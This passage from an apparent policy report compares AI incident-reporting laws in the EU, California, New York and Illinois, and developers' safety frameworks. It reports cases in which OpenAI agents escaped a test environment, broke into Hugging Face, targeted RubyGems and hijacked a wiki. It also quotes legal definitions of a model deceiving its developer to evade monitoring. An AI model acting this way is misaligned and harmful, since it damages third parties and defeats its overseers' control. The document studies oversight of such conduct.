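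If the enzyme team had found its toxin result in a very large general-purpose model, the result would belong in the model report. The AI Office might not see it until the model was on sale, perhaps months after the team found it. The Code sets shorter deadlines only for incidents, and those deadlines depend on the harm.

| What the model led to, or probably led to | First report due |
| --- | --- |
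| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | Within 5 days |
| A person's death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Within 15 days |

The deadline for the first report runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Act itself only requires providers to report "without undue delay", so these deadlines matter most for companies that have signed the code of practice.

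The company still has to decide whether an incident is "serious". The Act defines the term by listing harms much like those in the table, but DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised this. The Commission has tried to reduce the legal risk of reporting. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reporting template makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

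OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral all signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act and has to show the AI Office in some other way that it complies.

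### Research and unreleased models

The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the definition of a general-purpose model repeats this second exemption by excluding models used for research or prototyping before release.

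A university could therefore train an enormous model purely for science without having to report anything to the Commission. A company that trains one for sale must notify the Commission of its size, often before training ends, but it is uncertain how much else it must report before release. A company that uses its model only internally is probably exempt, unless the model is essential to a product or service it sells, or affects people's rights. This exemption could matter a great deal if a laboratory keeps its best model for its own researchers.

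The limits of the exemption became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably fell outside the reporting duty because the test was internal and the model unreleased, while the duty applies to providers of models already on the market. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on both test and commercial flights.

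By contrast, Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think the duty to report covers this attack, although it may not cover future ones. The involvement of a released model supports their view. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available in Europe. If the Act covers the attack only because that model was involved, it would not cover the same attack by unreleased models alone.

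The exemption might also not apply because it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that breaks into another company has reached the real world. But MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes a test that was supposed to be contained. The Act describes real-world testing as something a developer does to gather data, and an escape does not fit that description well.

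Küsters seems right that the wording leaves a gap, even if the Hugging Face attack isn't quite an example of it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. Such coverage is a reasonable aim, since developers run their most alarming tests before release, but a court would have to reconcile it with the exemption. Küsters suggests that the Commission clarify the point in the Code or in guidance.

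### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on sale. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, test a model, order a provider to reduce risks, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). In serious cases it can restrict a model's availability in Europe. A regulation that took effect on 10 August covers how providers must give access to a model for testing and how the Commission appoints independent experts to help (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

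These penalties are large compared with the American ones. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the maximum expected penalty is €60 million, compared with $100,000 under California's law.

The Commission first used its powers on 24 August. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of general-purpose models received requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models posed systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports what the Commission wanted to know about safety:

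- how the companies stopped people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they gave outside evaluators, and what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations
- how they monitored the use of a model after release

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules.

It is less clear how binding these requests were. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* calls them legally binding and warns of fines of up to 3% of turnover for ignoring one. Euractiv agrees that companies had to answer, but says the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not responding.

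Virkkunen at first declined to identify the recipients, but in October she confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the AI Office had found that the documents the two American companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. The Commission was still reviewing companies' replies in October. A request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law, and the Commission may never need to fine anyone if its questions lead companies to fix problems. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the data company Veeam said he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year.

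### Incidents that outsiders found

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. A Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv, for *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, that the company did not report an earlier episode in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers made that episode public in September, alleging that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly. That is plausible, but if the agents did only what OpenAI described, the company may not have been obliged to report the episode.

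Outside researchers found a third episode, in which OpenAI's agents had turned a German wiki into a message board, and accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported it. Asked about the wiki on 7 September, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* took him to mean a report on the wiki, but eleven days later Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported that episode. Regnier may have been referring to the Hugging Face report; his words, as quoted in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), are ambiguous. Outsiders cannot check, because the Commission has not published the report and would not say when it arrived.

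### Does the AI Office only read what it is sent?

The case for the European arrangement is that companies draft their own frameworks and a public body with real powers reviews them. A Code's detailed rules can also change faster than a statute. If a company writes a weak framework, the AI Office can ask for more, test the model itself and order changes. This meets all of Bovens's conditions for accountability, and the AI Office can do much more than CAISI can under its voluntary agreements.

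Sceptics reply that the regulator learns nearly everything it knows from the company. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance makes this point about the Hugging Face attack, although it adds that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently. Küsters reports that OpenAI's own monitoring missed its agents' behaviour for about two months, until an unrelated outage exposed it. The Code's deadlines could not have helped during those months, because they start only when the company knows about the behaviour.

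The AI Office has some information sources of its own. Engineers and contractors can use an anonymous whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its provider. The public complaints tool is less useful because, according to Help Net Security, it does not cover the duties on general-purpose models. The panel of 60 scientists can raise an alert, but its members don't work inside the laboratories. The Office also has few staff. According to Agence Europe, 40 of its 140 employees work on AI safety, and they have to cover companies in America and China as well as Europe.

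The sceptics overstate their case about models on the market. The AI Office can test such a model and compare the results with the provider's report, so a company that hides a dangerous ability takes a considerable risk. But they are largely right about events inside a laboratory before release. The Office has no inspectors there, the law may not require a report, and outside researchers exposed two of the three OpenAI episodes. In the inequality c < pF, the Act has made F large but has done much less to raise p.

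Companies sometimes report incidents without the threat of a fine. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers took effect, its officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their hacking incidents before going public, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. But both companies were about to announce the incidents anyway, so they had little to lose by telling the Commission first. Their reports are therefore weak evidence of what they would do with an incident they hoped to keep quiet.

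### Duties in other countries

Few governments require even this much. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. Some American states have since passed their own mandates. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large models to assess and manage their risks and submit the results to a minister. Britain has no comparable duty and relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

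China also intervenes earlier in one respect. A company must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. In practice this works much like prior approval. But the requirement applies only to public services, so it would not cover a laboratory that uses its model only internally. The European rules have a similar gap.

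*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) compared 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The comparison comes from the World Internet Conference, whose contributors include Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Tencent. It measures whether arrangements exist on paper, so it can't show how many incidents those governments hear about.

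## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to write and publish their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. A developer that departs from its published framework can face a penalty. California passed the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with close copies that take effect in January 2027. Companies that sign Europe's Code of Practice similarly write their own safety frameworks, which they send to a regulator.

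SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The bill does not require developers to get approval before training or releasing a model, so they keep almost all of their research autonomy.

### California's SB 53, step by step

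*California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a public database of AI rules, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by moving work to a later stage. If the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is also a "large frontier developer".

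Every frontier developer must report serious incidents, but only large ones need a safety framework and are subject to the Act's penalties. The Act would therefore not penalise a start-up with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue for hiding a disaster, even though the start-up would have a duty to report it.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures the developer would then take, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of unreleased model weights. The state does not set the thresholds. The developer must review the framework once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A change can weaken the framework. Because a developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, a cautious lawyer would advise it not to promise much.

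When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of material removed and keep the full version for five years.

The Act also covers models that a company uses only internally, where European law is weakest. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule if it tells the Office in writing. The summaries are confidential. They give the state some information about these risks before a model is released, based on the developer's own assessments.

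### What counts as a critical safety incident

The incident rules depend on the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyber-attack or a crime such as murder or theft; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

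A "critical safety incident" is then any of four events.

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

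Only the fourth kind of critical safety incident can occur before anyone is hurt or anything is damaged. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody had yet been injured, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident. Under the European Code, the company would have five days to report the theft.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police rather than the Office. The Office's reporting form must have fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. The Office must review the report and may pass it on, but the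 Act does not give the Office power to question the developer or stop the model.

The enzyme model from the earlier example is too small and too specialised for the Act to cover. If the same toxin result turned up in a frontier model, it still would not be an incident, because nothing has happened yet. It might belong in the next quarterly summary or the report published at release. But the Act excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. The team leader believes that published methods do nearly as well as her model, so she could honestly conclude she has nothing to summarise.

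The Act bars developers from punishing a "covered employee", a category that includes only some staff, for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and show the disclosures to directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

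The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who discovered the toxin result by chance would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act much closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the amendment replaced a test based on computation with the $500 million revenue test for large developers. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one.

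New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents. The original Act required developers to disclose them within 72 hours, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, and the final Act does too. Developers send the reports to the state's Department of Financial Services, which may share them with the attorney general and other agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

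Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It uses California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, but its 72-hour reporting period begins earlier, when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This would make it harder for a company to investigate for two months and then claim that it had only just "discovered" the incident.

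| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
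| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

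The California and Illinois whistleblower rules both require an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, and California's Act specifies more of what an employee can win in court. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which compares the three laws, describes the Illinois rules as stronger, but the texts of the two laws don't really support this.

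Illinois, like New York but unlike California, has a filing requirement. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current statement on file identifying itself, its owners and a contact for officials. This resembles a licence, but the Act does not require the agency to assess the model or the developer's plans. Late filers can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Large developers must also share the cost of administering the Act, so the agency's budget should depend less on legislative funding than the federal testing centre's does.

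Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the rules on frameworks, public reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The state also gets a redacted copy, and the Act does not entitle officials to demand the full report.

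The auditor must check one section of the Act, but the duty to report incidents is in another. An auditor might still come across a concealed incident, since the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. But the Act does not expressly require anyone to look for unreported incidents.

### A $1 million fine and a company with billions

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million, California's maximum penalty, in about 26 minutes. If reporting an incident would cost it 2% of one day's revenue, or about $1.1 million, in delays and lost customers, the inequality c < pF would not hold even if discovery were certain, and the developer would save money by staying silent.

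The New York and Illinois laws only slightly increase the incentive to report. From January 2027, a developer that hid one incident from all three states could owe up to $3 million for first violations. If it had already violated the New York and Illinois laws, the total could be $7 million. Attorneys general could seek further penalties if the developer also made a false statement about the incident and broke its own framework. Even so, a company this size would probably regard the fines as a minor expense.

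The penalty is also flat, so it is the smallest share of revenue for the companies with the most advanced models. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold and 0.005% for the developer with $20 billion.

Private parties also put pressure on companies to comply. If a company breaks a rule in its own published framework, an injured person's lawyers can cite the breach. Investors can sue over false statements, which matters to a company preparing to sell shares. Business customers may refuse to buy from a supplier that has broken a safety law. Researchers and journalists can check a company's conduct against its framework.

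Developers also have other reasons not to report incidents. California may pass an incident report to the federal government, whose Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market overnight in June 2026. A developer may therefore worry more about what the federal government would do with the report than about California's fine. California did make reporting less risky by exempting incident reports from its public records law.

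### Incidents that nobody reports

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned after the 2024 veto, recommended adverse-event reporting for AI, like the systems drug regulators use to learn about side effects. It argued that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every harm, and that existing regulators could often act on what they learned without new powers over AI.

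Under-reporting is a familiar weakness of these reporting systems. Doctors report only a small fraction of the side effects their patients suffer, even though most have no reason to hide them. They put a symptom down to the illness, run out of time, or assume somebody else has reported it. An AI developer can make the same mistakes, and it also has a financial reason not to report.

This will make the states' statistics hard to interpret. Every year from January 2027, California's Office must produce an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. If the first California summary contains no incidents, that could mean that developers had none, failed to recognise them, or chose not to report them. It could also mean that the definition is too narrow, because an event that almost killed 50 people usually won't count.

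Drug regulators partly compensate by collecting reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers, and by checking them against medical records. California has started to collect reports from different sources. Members of the public can report incidents to the Office, so an outside researcher could report a company's agents for misbehaving on someone else's website. However, the Office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

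### Private inspectors, and who pays them

A state agency that lacks the staff to check a developer could have private experts do it under the agency's supervision. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, makes the fullest case for this. Under his plan, the government would authorise several private bodies, and developers could choose to submit to oversight by one. A developer that met the body's standard of care would get protection from tort lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

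Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly. Companies change their models almost every week, and several compute thresholds missed a generation of "reasoning" models because much of their ability came from training after the main run. He would therefore have the inspectors examine the whole company, including its unreleased models and research practices. Competition between private bodies would show which methods worked. An intermediary could also pass safety information between rivals, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

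This would suit a developer that wants to choose its own research, because an inspector with technical knowledge can judge an unusual project on its merits. It also gives the developer a reason to let the inspector in, whereas a $1 million fine gives it little reason to do so.

The objection to Ball's proposal is that a company may choose the most lenient inspector. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks selling mortgage bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and many top-rated bonds went bad. An agency that gave low ratings could lose the next contract. Ball accepts that a "race to the bottom" is a danger and includes safeguards against it, but they would depend on a government able to tell a careful inspector from a lenient one, even though his argument begins from doubts about whether government can keep up with the technology.

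California has considered versions of the idea in SB 813. *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, names Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. In the 2025 version, a private body applying for the role would have audited its own independence, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, although the attorney general could have revoked its designation if its plan was misleading. A later, tougher version would have set up a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for the inspectors to apply, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

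Amendments on 24 August 2026 removed the commission from the bill. BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed the removal and new wording under which no developer has to hire a verifier to operate in California, but still considered a state framework premature. Newsom signed the bill on 9 September.

The law now creates a voluntary scheme in which a state agency sets requirements for the expertise, methods and independence of "independent verification organizations", according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. That summary doesn't mention protection from lawsuits, which was the incentive in Ball's plan. A developer might still pay for an assessment to reassure customers or insurers, but one that wants to hide a problem can decline.

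Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. CIO Dive reports that it sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence and transparency. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, a registered auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company it is auditing. It must also turn down work if it has a financial, business or other relationship likely to impair its independence. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the attorney general.

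Illinois has fewer rules for auditors but makes the audit compulsory. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. These rules stop a company from paying for a particular result, but it can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year, as the six companies that signed the White House Accord apparently can too. Illinois could fix this quite cheaply, because its agency will already collect fees from every large developer. The legislature could let the agency choose the auditors and pay them from those fees.

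Still, a paid auditor who reads unredacted documents will probably learn more than a state official who receives a four-item incident report. The auditor also has to disclose conflicts of interest and sign the findings. The signature gives the auditor some reason to be careful, because the company might later be found to have ignored its own framework.

### Washington against the states

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. IAPP says the order relies mainly on lawsuits by the Department of Justice and cuts to federal broadband funding. The order did not repeal any state law, which a president cannot do alone. The department would have to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, and in 2026 there was still no federal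 statute on frontier AI for SB 53 to conflict with.

Illinois passed its law regardless. Lawmakers there estimated that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a developer can hardly avoid all of them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws have in effect set a national standard. Only California's was in force during 2026, so the other two could not lead to a penalty before January 2027.

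SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. California's Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting as a substitute if its standards are at least substantially equivalent to SB 53's. The White House Accord would not qualify, since it does not require companies to report incidents to the government. Illinois also requires any substitute to include outside audits comparable to those required by its own law.

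A developer that chooses the federal substitute and then fails to meet it violates California's Act. So if the White House issued a strict enough reporting standard without penalties, and California designated it, the state's attorney general could enforce it against any large developer that had opted in.

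## Safety standards that developers write for themselves

California, New York and Illinois can penalise a large developer for departing from its own safety framework, so the strength of those laws depends partly on what developers choose to write. Under its framework, a developer decides which abilities count as dangerous, tests its models for them and announces the result. The developer therefore writes the trigger for notification as well as judging whether the facts meet it, whereas most of the rules discussed so far leave the notifying party at most the judgement.

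### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model is "High" if it meaningfully helps a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) make a known weapon. It is "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or if it can, without human help, run the equipment to make a biological threat.

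1. Staff test it during development and before release, and try to bring out its full abilities.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, assesses the risk and recommends safeguards.
3. A High model needs those safeguards before release. For a Critical model, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.
4. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

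Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) have much the same parts.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abilities with a threshold | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
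| Testing | Results go into a risk report every three to six months | During development and before release | "Early warning" tests, with an alert level meant to go off before a model becomes critical |
| Safeguards | The company's own plan, plus stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry | Before release at High, during development at Critical | Security and release controls, which Google may choose once a model reaches the threshold |
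| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | Google's internal governance bodies |
| Contact with governments | Shares likely routes to a weapon with policymakers, once a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold | Consults American officials about nuclear and radiological risks | "May engage" governments |

The same ability can therefore trigger safeguards at one company but not at another. For example, Google has a threshold for manipulation, while OpenAI does not. Anthropic has no threshold for cyber-attacks, although the hacking abilities of its Mythos model led White House officials to consider mandatory review. Anthropic can still restrict such a model, and it describes its threshold policy as only one part of its approach to safety.

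The thresholds are also high. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons applies to those that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The enzyme team's toxins do not spread from person to person, so they might well fall below both thresholds.

### The author can change the rule

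In its first policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause developing and releasing models if it could not put adequate protections in place before the models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, and both depend on its competitors. If it is clearly ahead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Both promises apply only to models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. They would not cover a model that could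 help design a pandemic virus but had neither of these abilities. In other cases, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing.

Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace. This is a serious argument, and it applies to any voluntary standard in a competitive industry. But outsiders can now hardly tell when the promise applies, because that depends on what rivals have built but not yet released. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell, too.

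Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

Smaller changes can matter too. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months because, according to its public log of revisions, the shorter one led to rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). If a model sets off an alert but Google DeepMind judges that it is still far from the critical level, the company may change the alert level.

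Each of these changes could be sensible, since a company should be able to reset a false alarm. Regulators change their rules too, but they usually have to consult the public first, and a court can sometimes overturn the result. Anthropic only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, and then get its board's approval. It issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some changes made the policy stricter. In April, for example, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

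### The author judges its own case

In June 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos 5 had crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In the system card, which describes a developer's tests of a new model, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

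Anthropic had revised that threshold two weeks earlier, on 26 May, to "better track the threat model of concern", according to its log. The test is now whether a model could stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The 2025 test was whether a model could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 sounds rather closer to the 2025 test than to the new one.

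The new test may well be better, because replacing a specialist is a more definite idea than uplift. But Anthropic wrote the test, applied it and announced the result, all within about two weeks, and an outsider has no good way to tell whether the wording affected the result. The result also mattered to governments, because if Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's policy would have committed the company to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share them with policymakers.

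OpenAI was quicker than Anthropic to act on incomplete evidence, in its case about hacking. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical. The difference between the companies may come from their models rather than their standards. This is hard to check because each company used its own test for a different danger, and neither framework required an outsider to confirm the result.

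Even a conscientious developer can find it hard to tell whether its model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As an extra precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Anthropic was candid about the subjectivity, but the people making the assessments worked for the company selling the model.

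Anthropic's policy does include some outside checks:

- The board and the trust must approve a risk report if its case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals posing similar risks.
- Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. Anthropic's own leaders, its board or the trust decide whether these conditions apply. The trust can also request a review at any time.
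- About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its procedures.

Anthropic limits the yearly check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The checker could find that a risk report was late, but would not consider whether Anthropic was right about Mythos 5. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, makes a similar criticism of Google's framework, calling its new governance section thin and finding that it still relies on internal judgement.

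### What developers promise to tell governments

Google DeepMind writes, "Where appropriate, we may engage relevant external actors, including governments". This wording never requires Google to contact an official, because Google decides when contact is appropriate and "may" makes it optional even then.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit, measured how common such wording is in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Individual researchers gave each criterion a first score between 0% and 100%, and two others reviewed all the scores. The team marked down "may" and "as appropriate" and gave more credit for "will". The median company scored 18% overall. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on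 every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Company | Overall score | Sharing information with industry and government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 10% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 24% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 50% |
| Amazon | 18% | 75% |

Seven of the 12 companies scored 25% or less on sharing information. OpenAI mentioned working with government but did not specify what it would share. (SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason for some caution about G42's score.)

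The wording of these standards can also weaken between versions. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI committed in February 2025 to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, but by August its framework read "we may notify".

Anthropic earned its 90% partly because the 2025 version of its policy promised to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than the company's basic standard. The July 2026 version no longer contains this promise, which was the clearest part of one of the two best-graded commitments in the study. The policy still offers to share routes to novel weapons with policymakers, and Anthropic must still make any notifications the law requires.

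Companies increasingly put those legal requirements in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. A state attorney general would presumably enforce the compliance document, but it is less clear that anyone could enforce a promise made only in the voluntary framework.

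At least one change since the study has been an improvement. In the study, all 12 companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic now promises that the outside reviewers of its risk reports may publish their criticisms, as long as they leave out confidential information.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

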